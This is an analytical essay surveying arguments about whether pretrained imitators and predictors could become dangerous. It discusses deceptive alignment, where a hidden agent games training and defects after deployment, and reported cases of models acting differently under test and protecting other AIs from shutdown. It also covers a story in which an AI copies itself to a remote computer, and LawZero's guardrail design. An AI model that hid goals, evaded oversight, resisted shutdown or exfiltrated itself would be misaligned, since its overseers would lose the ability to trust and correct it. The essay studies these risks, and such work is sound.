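Both sides accept that the hypothesis is coherent but disagree about how much weight it would get. Christiano observed that even the ordinary explanation of the data is complicated, since it has to specify the laws of physics and the place in the universe where the data come from. The hypothesis might get more weight if the beings broadcast only data from worlds that are important and exploitable.

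Cohen and Hutter respond that the beings also have to pick the right place in the right world, so this choice adds the same complexity to both explanations. And if it helps to focus on important and exploitable worlds, a program can sample from those worlds without simulating any beings.

Suppose that a hypothesis that directly defines the set of important and exploitable worlds takes 200 bits, and one that simulates beings who broadcast samples from that set takes 220. All else being equal, the second hypothesis gets $2^{-20}$ of the weight of the first, or about a millionth. If the second takes only 180 bits, it gets about a million times more weight than the first.

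Cohen and Hutter expect the hypothesis with the beings to need a longer program, because intelligence alone doesn't imply this behavior. The beings would also have to be willing to devote resources to an impractical scheme without ever learning whether it worked. A defender could answer that a very short program might produce a universe where life evolves and works out which worlds are important, while a direct definition has to spell out what makes a world important. Nobody has counted the bits, so Cohen and Hutter's argument makes the hypothesis look implausible but doesn't refute it. They add that if the hypothesis with the beings really were simpler, we should believe that something like Descartes's demon has been feeding us our own experiences. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle which program is shorter.

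It is also unclear whether the beings could do what the argument requires. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant thought the beings would have to understand the ideal predictor well enough to control it, using much less computing power than the predictor needs to run. Another replied that such gaps in computing power are common, since algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency.

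According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build. A real network can't run every program, so any threat of this kind would have to come from the network reasoning about such beings in a much cruder way.

### A simulated person who plans

In a 2023 post on Twitter, Yudkowsky pointed out that a system that can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning must contain the ability to do those things. This is hard to deny, but the danger comes from a further premise, stated by Cohen and Hutter, that the reasoning subroutine will discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends and will therefore take control.

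They reply that a means-end reasoner must be given a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and that it then returns a plan. To predict an executive who wants to manufacture computers, the imitator might run such a reasoner as a subroutine, with that goal and with keystrokes as the available actions. The subroutine would return a series of emails and bank transfers, but no computers would be made unless something sent the emails and moved the money.

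The plan could carry itself out only if the available actions consisted of writing values into the memory of the machine running the subroutine, because returning the plan would then be the same as executing it. Predicting an executive gives the imitator no reason to set up the problem that way.

This is a convincing argument against a hidden reasoner with its own agenda, but it doesn't cover software agents, in which a program actually sends the emails. In that case, the plan is still the simulated executive's, and the danger depends on what kind of person the model is simulating and how much power the software has.

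Cohen and Hutter also argue that an imitator needs only the human kind of means-end reasoning, which is decent but a bit lazy, not the kind that uses every available resource. This is less certain, because predicting text can take more ability than writing it, and internet text includes things no human planned, such as games between chess programs. A network might learn from such material to plan better than any person, although what it learned would be about chess.

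### A subagent that waits for deployment

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of deceptive alignment in a 2019 paper on learned optimization. Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation by comparing two networks that fit the training data equally well. The first simulates how a person would respond and outputs the result. The second contains an agent with an unrelated goal. The agent knows it is in training and that training will change it if it predicts badly, so it imitates people well to protect its goal, then pursues that goal once people start using the network.

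Training scores only the predictions, so it can't distinguish the two networks directly. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, and according to Cohen and Hutter, all the examples in the Hubinger paper involved reinforcement learning. Hubinger and many others believe the argument applies to any kind of training, but Cohen and Hutter think the paper gives little support for extending it to imitators.

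The first objection is that the agent has no reason to hold the beliefs that the story requires. The prediction task doesn't require it to think of itself as something that will still exist after the next weight update. There is also no fact about what it should identify with; an agent can choose actions well just by knowing their consequences.

The objection shows that these beliefs aren't automatic, but a network trained on text about how companies train language models has all the information it needs to form them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which models recognized that they were being tested and adjusted their behavior. These models had been through post-training, so the experiments show that real products can act on such beliefs, but not that pretraining alone would produce them.

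Cohen and Hutter's second objection is that training would gradually remove the agent. The second network must contain a part that predicts what a person would do, and the only useful thing the agent does during training is approve that part's output. A component that always approves the output would work just as well, and training could repurpose the agent's weights for something more useful, such as detecting exceptions to the usual prediction.

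The agent can't prevent this, because approving is its only acceptable choice, and it can't use a single choice to control how training changes its many weights. If the agent shares its weights with the predicting part, it should still fade. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that can identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings, but gradually loses the ability to identify artists if its developers stop training it on audio.

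They say that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends partly on the network's design. It also has a technical weakness, because training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the output. Suppose the agent gives its approval through a gate, a unit whose value follows the standard logistic curve from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The gate's sensitivity to its input is $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is its current value. At $s = 0.5$ this is 0.25, but at $s = 0.9999$ it is about 0.0001, so the signal that reaches the agent's weights through the gate is about 2,500 times weaker. An agent that always approves might therefore change very slowly.

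Other pressures would still act on a hidden agent, including competition for the same weights and the common practice of slightly shrinking all weights during training. The objection makes it doubtful that such an agent would survive a long training run, but how quickly it would disappear is an empirical question. The objection is also less relevant once reward training begins, because an agent that plans ahead may improve the score, and training would then tend to preserve it.

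### Explaining what people write instead of imitating it

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, thinks that an imitator's humanlike behavior is part of the problem, though Cohen and Hutter find it reassuring. People want to survive, protect their allies and sometimes lie, and a model that learns to write as they do can pick up these tendencies without anyone intending it.

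In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin was surprised that Bengio put so much emphasis on pretraining, because companies put enormous effort into making their models pursue explicit goals and Wiblin thought things were more likely to go wrong there. Bengio said he worries about both. He mentioned experiments in which models went against their instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds it hard to attribute this to reward, since it isn't clear what the model gains, but a person might do the same. This is suggestive evidence that the tendency comes from pretraining, though reward training could have strengthened it in ways nobody has identified.

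The two positions are partly compatible. LawZero's examples don't contradict Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction, because a good imitation of a person could still lie or resist being shut down. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned about systems that combine human drives with superhuman abilities, and human history is a poor guide to what such systems would do.

LawZero's proposed alternative is the Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts: the actions available to a system, its preferences about the world, and its intelligence. They want to build a highly intelligent system with as few available actions and preferences as possible. In their view, a language model that only predicts text has no preferences as a predictor, but it often generates goal-directed text because human writers pursue goals.

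The Scientist AI would therefore learn to explain what people write. Software would first convert the training text into statements that are almost certainly true, a step LawZero calls contextualization. "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a particular source made this claim on a particular date. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would appear as plain facts.

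A network called the Predictor would then learn to estimate the probability that a given statement is true. One possible explanation for why someone made a claim is that the claim is true, so learning to explain claims also trains the Predictor to judge plain factual statements, even on subjects where the data contain only people's opinions. Users would ask their questions in the same factual form, to get the Predictor's own probability estimate instead of a prediction of what a person would say.

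Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet flooded with posts claiming the Earth is flat. An ordinary base model would learn to make the claim more often. If the ideal Scientist AI had previously given a flat Earth a probability of one in a million, and such a flood were twice as likely on a flat Earth, it would raise the probability only to two in a million. It would treat the posts mostly as evidence about the people who wrote them.

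### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, who include Michael Cohen, tries to prove that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor with a hidden agenda. Training aims at the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign after seeing the data. If $P_0$ is the reasoner's starting distribution and $D_n$ is the fixed set of $n$ training records, the target for a statement $y$ in a context $x$ is

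$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

The main restriction on training is *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in training may favor one version of the Predictor over another because of what would happen when people used its answers. For example, developers can score a forecast against fixed data, but they can't choose between two versions according to which one led to better outcomes after release. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. The Predictor can still answer questions about the consequences of an action, including the release of its own answers.

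The paper also states this requirement mathematically. It considers any swap of possible futures that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as exchanging heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training must treat two Predictors the same way if they differ only by such a swap. The paper proves that the target $P_n$ has the corresponding symmetry, so it can't favor one of two futures that are interchangeable in this sense. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls such a system "disinterested" because it has no stake in the outcomes of its predictions.

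A guardrail then checks each answer. The designers specify a harmful event $H$, and the Predictor estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of $H$. The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, so going from a 1% chance of harm to a 2% chance raises them by about 0.7. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

A Predictor counts as dangerous if, despite this guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than some acceptable limit, as judged by the ideal probabilities $P_n$. The theorem says that at every step of training,

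$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If all the Predictors that random initialization could produce are sorted into groups with similar losses, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that fraction within a group. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every group, and training increases that fraction by a factor of at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

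The proof is short. Within each group, the dangerous share is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ at initialization, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. Averaging over the groups gives the bound. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once they assume that $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, and that neither number can be computed in practice. The safety case therefore depends on their less formal arguments that both are small.

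### Whether coordinated deception would be rare

Bengio and colleagues restrict the theorem to harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause. For these, the Predictor would have to underestimate the risk many times, in a pattern that keeps a harmful plan going. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 safety-critical replies to each. If 1% of Predictors in a group would wrongly approve any given reply, and the errors were independent, the fraction that would approve all 10,000 would be

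$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

The paper says that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a similar calculation for Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, a player who chooses moves at random has about a $10^{-200}$ chance of playing a winning game.

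The Go example also shows why rarity at the start of training isn't enough to rule out dangerous Predictors. AlphaZero began with random weights too, and it learned to win because training rewarded winning. The safety case relies on the absence of any similar signal favoring dangerous Predictors. Without such a signal, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be large only if some feature that training responds to happened to be common among dangerous Predictors.

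The independence assumption matters more than the paper's caveat suggests. All of a network's answers come from the same weights, so one flaw can cause thousands of errors. A Predictor that consistently underestimates slow psychological harm might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one Predictor in a thousand had this flaw, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be about 0.001, however many replies the harm required.

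The paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the loss. It argues that the Predictor must also answer related questions consistently, so training would penalize a misunderstanding that made its answers inconsistent. That penalty should correct an obvious misunderstanding, but it is less reassuring about subtle harms on which there is little data.

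Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim by searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Such a search could refute a low estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many, but it couldn't confirm one. Random sampling is also a poor way to study accurate Predictors, because a network with random weights almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

Even a perfect Predictor might be unsafe if the ideal probabilities are wrong. The theorem defines danger by $P_n$, and the paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize every hazard. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the best explanation of the data involved a malicious agent, the Predictor would also predict harm from that agent, which would make the guardrail more cautious. In Christiano's scenario, however, the beings control the data that the hypothesis predicts, so they could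 also supply false answers to questions about harm. The theorem wouldn't count a Predictor that repeated those answers as dangerous. LawZero therefore still needs a reason to think these hypotheses would get little weight, such as the one Cohen and Hutter give.

Another assumption is that a statement keeps its ordinary meaning inside the Predictor. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he named this one. If "this action is safe" came to mean something like "an expert would call this action safe", the guardrail would again be reporting what people say. Bengio said he has arguments against this but can't completely rule it out, and he proposed tests that compare the Predictor's understanding of statements with that of an ordinary language model.

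Much of the system also remains to be built. The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no complete method, and it reports no experiments. To keep the Predictor from favoring self-fulfilling answers, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask it how likely an event would be if it gave a particular answer. They don't yet know how to ensure that its responses to these hypothetical questions are accurate.

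Finally, many customers want agents, and a good predictor is easy to turn into one. Wiblin noted that a program could use a predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a goal and then take the best one. Bengio plans to build agents in roughly this way, but he recognizes that an agent searching for highly rated actions may find ones the Predictor has overrated. He wants the Predictor to report its confidence in each estimate, so that the system can reject actions whose estimates are unreliable. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover these agents, and its assumptions no longer hold if developers train the Predictor on the results of its own actions.

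## Arguments that accurate prediction can itself do harm

Even a predictor with no agent hidden inside it can produce dangerous text, because that text may be the most accurate prediction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* examines this problem in the most detail. It proposes using a predictor to get research that people could have written but haven't. For example, a user supplies the start of an excellent paper on AI safety, and the model predicts the rest. The result is fairly safe if the model predicts what an able human researcher would write, but it may not be if the model predicts what an AI with unknown aims would write.

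### When an AI is the likelier author

The paper uses chess as an example. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional people, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. As AI improves, the same becomes true of other kinds of work, so asking for a better text makes an AI author more likely.

Suppose that AIs wrote 1% of the documents that could match a request, and that 10% of those reach the requested quality, compared with 0.01% of the human ones. Bayes' rule then gives

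$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{quality}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.91$$

If 100,000 documents include about 100 good ones by AIs and 10 good ones by people, a user who asks a model only for a good document is mostly asking for an AI's work. The model's output then reflects the goals it predicts that AI would have. If it predicts that the AI would deceive its readers, an accurate prediction is a deceptive text.

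For this to happen, the predictor only has to know that a malign AI could exist. It doesn't have to be superintelligent or to have read anything by such an AI. The paper compares it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow. This is a good reason not to trust the output, but a weaker reason to expect it to manipulate anyone successfully, since the researcher can only guess at what would work.

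The paper also reports an early sign of such guessing. A GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When the byline came at the top instead, the model gave the name Sophia, so it may have inferred an AI author from its own prose. But the model had been through post-training, which may have taught it to call itself an AI.

AI-written text was rare when the paper came out in January 2023. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that an AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages, and the overall figure was rising by about eight percentage points a year.

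If the AI share is 24% instead of 1%, the probability of an AI author in the example rises from 91% to 99.7%. The threshold at which an AI becomes the more likely author changes more. AI documents must reach the requested quality 99 times as often as human ones at a 1% share, but only just over three times as often at 24%. These figures are rough, because the 24% includes human writing that an AI only edited, and developers don't train on a random sample of the web. On .edu sites the share was 6.1%, so the threshold there is about 15 times.

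Most of this new text comes from ordinary language models, however, so it is now common and usually harmless for a model to infer that an AI wrote something. Requests that no existing AI could meet are more dangerous, because the model has to predict a more capable author based on what was written about AI in its training data. The paper's main advice, to predict only humans, has also become hard to follow because companies use post-training to make chatbots answer as an AI assistant. They do this partly because, as the paper recognizes, a model that predicts a human will present itself as one. For these chatbots, the risk depends on which kind of AI the model predicts.

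### Why rarer requests carry more risk

A user might try to rule out an AI author by describing a world without powerful AI. But a prompt can only supply observations, such as news reports, and a capable enough AI could fake those. Let $f$ be the probability, in the model's view, that a malign AI already exists and can fake whatever the user describes. Let $p$ be the probability that the same observations would arise without one. If the AI would certainly fake them, the probability that it is behind them is

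$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,p}$$

If $f$ is one in a million and the requested observations had a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising naturally, the probability that the AI is behind them is 0.1%. If that chance was one in a million, the probability is 50%, and if it was one in a billion, 99.9%. This applies even to innocent requests, because for a given $f$ the probability depends only on how unlikely the observations were to arise naturally.

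The assumption that the AI would certainly fake these particular observations is strong. If it would do so only one time in a thousand, the 50% point moves to requests with a one-in-a-billion chance. The model should still expect manipulation for sufficiently improbable requests.

To the extent that reward training works as conditioning, it can create such a request without anyone writing it. If a model originally solves a problem once in a million attempts, conditioning on a correct solution is a one-in-a-million request.

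The paper finds a similar limit in the probability the model assigns to its data coming from a simulation, since whoever runs a simulation can make anything happen in it. This resembles Christiano's argument about beings who broadcast data, except that here an unlikely request raises that probability. Prompting can't fix this, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. The paper suggests looking inside the network to check that it predicts one particular physical process of data collection.

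### Keeping the predicted author human

Several proposed remedies try to make powerful AI less likely in the world the model predicts. A user could describe a disaster at computer chip factories, or even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. But each such event is unlikely. If the model assigns a lower probability to a nuclear war than to an AI faking the news of one, mentioning the war makes powerful AI more likely in the predicted world.

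Training only on text from before powerful AI existed would lower $f$ itself, but would leave out everything recent. Developers could instead filter AI-written text out of newer data, so that the model learns to predict a record in which AIs never write. Filtering has become much less practical. The paper notes that if any AI text gets through, the record is no longer one in which AIs never write. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English. Even a perfect filter would not remove text that an AI had persuaded a person to write.

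Another option is to split a large project into small requests that people could plausibly fulfill. The requests have to be independent, because if a user feeds each answer into the next request, the improbabilities multiply. Three steps that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance have a one-in-a-billion chance together. Independent requests still carry a cumulative risk. If each has a 0.1% chance of producing a malign AI's work, a user should expect one such answer per thousand requests.

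The paper also considers accepting that an AI may be the author. A user could demand a proof that a program can check, but few useful answers take that form. A user could describe a world in which developers build AI by a safe method, but the user would have to know which methods are safe.

The most practical advice is to avoid requesting better work than the model can produce. Such a request makes the model more likely to predict text written by an AI, without improving the answer. The paper recommends trying a series of increasingly unlikely requests and stopping when the answers no longer improve. It describes the whole approach as unsafe for work beyond what some group of people could achieve in perhaps five years.

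Using predictions of the future to make AI safe is also somewhat circular. If the future is likely to contain malign AIs, an accurate prediction of future research may be a text that one of them would write. If malign AIs are unlikely, the prediction is safer but less necessary. This is why the paper puts so much effort into describing worlds that differ from the expected one.

The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose avoids much of this because it evaluates claims instead of continuing documents. If an AI wrote a document, that is a reason to doubt the source, and the Predictor does not need to write as that AI would.

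### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction can also do harm by influencing the events it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, calls a prediction performative when making it can change reality. The change may make the prediction wrong or make it come true.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The customers read the forecast before they decide. If the AI announces a probability $p$ of a bank run, the actual probability becomes

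$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The subtracted term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct once the newspaper publishes it. A forecast of 30% would be incorrect, because publishing it leads to a chance of about 25%. An honest forecaster could announce any of the three correct forecasts, and the bank's prospects depend on which one the forecaster picks.

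Accuracy is a poor guide to that choice. The table lists the pretraining loss of four forecasts, where lower is better.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.36 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other makes its failure likely. A forecast of about 97% scores best. It overstates the danger, but it also makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never equals the probability it brings about, unless it is 0% or 100%.

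*Conditioning Predictive Models* applies the same reasoning to a powerful predictor of world events. If such a system chose forecasts by how accurate they would be once released, it would favor highly predictable futures, and dead people are easier to predict than live ones. People might refuse to carry out a plan with a bad forecast, but their refusal would only favor futures that look good to them. Refusal also fails when each person gains by acting on the forecast. For example, people who read that a stock will fall do best to sell it, and their selling makes it fall.

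As janus pointed out, pretraining doesn't reward a model for influencing what it predicts. But the training text also contains no cases where the model's prediction affects the outcome, so training doesn't teach it to ignore its influence either. We therefore can't tell from its loss on old text how it would generalize to forecasting a future that depends on its answer.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods do lead to honest forecasts, such as repeatedly retraining a forecaster on the outcomes of its last forecast while treating those outcomes as fixed. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% leads to one of about 48%, and later forecasts keep falling toward 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to one of about 72%, and later ones rise toward 90%. Both sequences end in an honest forecast, but what happens to the bank depends on the first one.

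One possible remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast. To make that scenario believable, users could commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and then ask what would happen if it gave that result. But other predictors might still influence the same events, and the model might treat their forecasts as copies of its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that users probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI at all, which brings back the problem of unlikely requests. Asking only about past events avoids direct influence, but then the model can't be used to forecast.

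Bengio and colleagues propose taking a prediction's influence into account. Separate software would use the Predictor's answers to hypothetical questions to choose among the forecasts that would come true if issued, following criteria that people can audit. In the newspaper example, someone would have to specify that a solvent bank is the better outcome. If the Predictor's answers are accurate, this approach is more convincing than hoping that a model will overlook its own influence.

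### An AI that recognizes itself in a story

In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI called HQU learns both by predicting text and by earning rewards. It reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that behaves well at first and then turns on people. HQU notices that its own training resembles Clippy's and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It begins to act more like Clippy, treats those actions as further evidence that it is Clippy, and eventually breaks into a remote computer and copies itself there.

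Cohen and Hutter restate the argument as it applies to a pure imitator. The imitator infers that its recent outputs are part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then produces the continuation it predicts, and so takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter add that Branwen considers this scenario plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

Their version leaves out the rewards, which cause much of the escalation in Branwen's story. Suppose Clippy would always break into the computer and a safe AI never would. A pure predictor that assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy would then break in about once in 100,000 runs. Its probability of being Clippy would go to 100% after that run and to 0% after every other run, so the average would stay at 0.001%. HQU's probability climbs because it predicts enormous rewards if it is Clippy, which makes it choose Clippy's actions more often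 than a pure predictor would. A rate of one in 100,000 could still matter for a model with millions of users, but the probability wouldn't keep climbing as it does in Branwen's story.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that an imitator has no reason to believe it is in such a story. Humans on Earth did write its training text, and that is also the better explanation of the text. They allow an exception when someone sets up the story on purpose, as when a user told the agent ChaosGPT to destroy humanity.

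This reply is now much weaker. When a chatbot reads back its half of a conversation, the true explanation of that text is that an AI wrote it, and the training text contains a lot of material about what AIs do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a list of terms to find documents about AI or hostile fictional machines, and flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. When they added stories about AI to the training text, this changed how the model acted as an AI assistant. A model still has to go from predicting what an AI would do to predicting what the AI in a takeover story would do, and the many ordinary AI conversations now in its data make that step less likely.

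The second reply is that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story will describe a takeover in general terms without giving a plan that works. Cohen and Hutter ask the reader to imagine writing such a story in a document connected to the internet. The character's victory would have no effect outside the story.

That remains a strong reply to the claim about takeover, but it is a weaker reply to concerns about smaller harms. A software agent writes commands, so it would naturally continue its story by writing another command. The plot might supply only the idea that the AI copies itself, while manuals and security papers in the training text supply the method. HQU escapes through a well-known type of attack on badly written websites. Many people could carry out that attack, so a model could follow the plot that far without superhuman planning.

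### Whether optimal behavior is simpler than human behavior

The AI researcher David Krueger raised a different concern in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a good imitator of people should learn a planning process, but probably not exactly the one people use. People plan over a limited time and want a limited amount of any one thing. The imitator might learn to plan without those limits, which would be dangerous. Krueger was very unsure how much this matters and noted that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless.

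Cohen and Hutter present the argument as one about simplicity. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a shorter description than "achieve X as a person would", which must also cover the person's laziness, habits and errors. An imitator that prefers simple explanations might therefore settle on the first description, and the best way to achieve X may involve taking control of everything that could interfere.

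They reply that the data rule out this explanation. Nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, and even very careful human work is easy to tell apart from planning of that kind. Suppose the optimal planner's description is 100 bits shorter than the human description, which gives it an initial advantage of $2^{100}$. This advantage halves with each human action to which the planner description assigns half the probability that the human description does, so 100 such actions cancel it. Training data contain vastly more than 100 such actions.

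An imitator might instead learn to act as people do in most situations, but optimally in a few where the recorded actions happened to be optimal. Cohen and Hutter consider this a needlessly complicated explanation of the data. They add that nobody could build a dataset of purely optimal actions, because people can't recognize which actions are optimal.

Both points are now weaker. People can't recognize every optimal action, but a program can check whether code passes its tests, and developers such as DeepSeek train new models on the successful outputs of reward-trained ones. Training text now comes partly from people and partly from systems trained to succeed at particular tasks. An imitator that behaved like a person in conversation and like an optimizer when its output will be tested would model this data accurately. Cohen and Hutter's basic argument, that an AI that took over and let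 humanity die would be a poor imitation of a person, is weaker for a system that also learns from AIs.

The reply about takeover is stronger. No training text records a successful takeover by a person or an AI, and a model that passes tests by any available means has learned a much narrower habit than seizing all available resources. A network might still learn to plan in general before it learns the limits that people put on planning. It would then be most dangerous partway through training, which matters mainly if developers connect it to tools at that stage.

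## Experiments on whether competence comes from pretraining or from reward

Reward training can turn a model that fails most math problems into one that solves most of them. Since 2025, researchers have used mostly small open models to try to find out how much of this gain comes from eliciting ability the model already had and how much is new ability.

### What a base model can do in many attempts

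The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1000 of about 63%. If reward training raises its pass@1 to 50%, the training may have only made correct answers more likely rather than taught the model a new ability, because the base model would probably have solved the problem within 1,000 tries.

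A benchmark score is an average over problems, so training can raise it at $k=1$ while lowering it at large $k$. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in math, programming and problems with images. For math they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. They drew $n$ answers to each problem, up to 1,024, counted the $c$ correct ones, and estimated pass@k as the chance that a random $k$ of those answers would include a correct one:

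$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With three correct answers out of 256, for example, pass@64 is about 58%.

The reward-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at $k=128$. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a contest for strong high-school students, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

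With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the 25 grade-school problems that it solved, but in less than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. Luck is even less likely in programming, where an answer has to pass every test, and the results there were similar.

The evidence that base models end up ahead is weaker than the evidence that they catch up. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six reinforcement learning methods. The table shows some of the results on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems.

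| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |

At 256 attempts, some of the trained models match or slightly outperform the base model. The clearest decline comes with longer training. Between 150 and 450 steps of GRPO, the model's score on Omni-MATH rose three points with a single attempt but fell more than four points with 256 attempts.

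When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell a lot, although the penalty should in theory help a model keep its variety.

A success shows that the base model can produce a solution, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. If none of 1,024 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The test also becomes useless on long tasks like Byrnes's imagined 20-step problem, because even if the base model can do every step, no practical number of attempts $k$ would show it.

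Larger and newer base models show the same kind of hidden ability. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models with 35 and 120 billion parameters can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, though few of their samples succeed.

### Better answers from an unchanged model

An imitator can outperform the people it imitates without any reward if those people make different mistakes. Even if one person in five gets 347 × 28 wrong, the wrong answers vary and the correct answer is the most common, so a program that always gives a good predictor's most likely answer is right every time. If most people made the same mistake, the program would make it too.

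In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained networks on chess games by players rated below a fixed limit. Networks with a limit of 1,000 or 1,300 played above that limit when they nearly always chose their most probable move. A network with a limit of 1,500 did not, apparently because its training games were less varied.

Most programs that run language models can favor likely tokens in this way, through a setting called temperature. At temperature 0.25, the program raises the probability of each possible next token to the fourth power and rescales. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that favoring likely tokens differs from favoring likely answers. Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and only the last two begin with the same word. At temperature 0.25, the program chooses that shared first word 84% of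 the time, because the two answers have a combined probability of 60%. If it raises the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power instead, it chooses the 40% answer 61% of the time.

Computing this second distribution exactly would require going through every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with a method called power sampling, which uses no reward or answer key. The model writes part of an answer, then the program picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. The program keeps the old or the new version, mostly according to which is more probable under the model. It repeats this ten times for each block of text, which takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

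The table compares it with GRPO training on competition math. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
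| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
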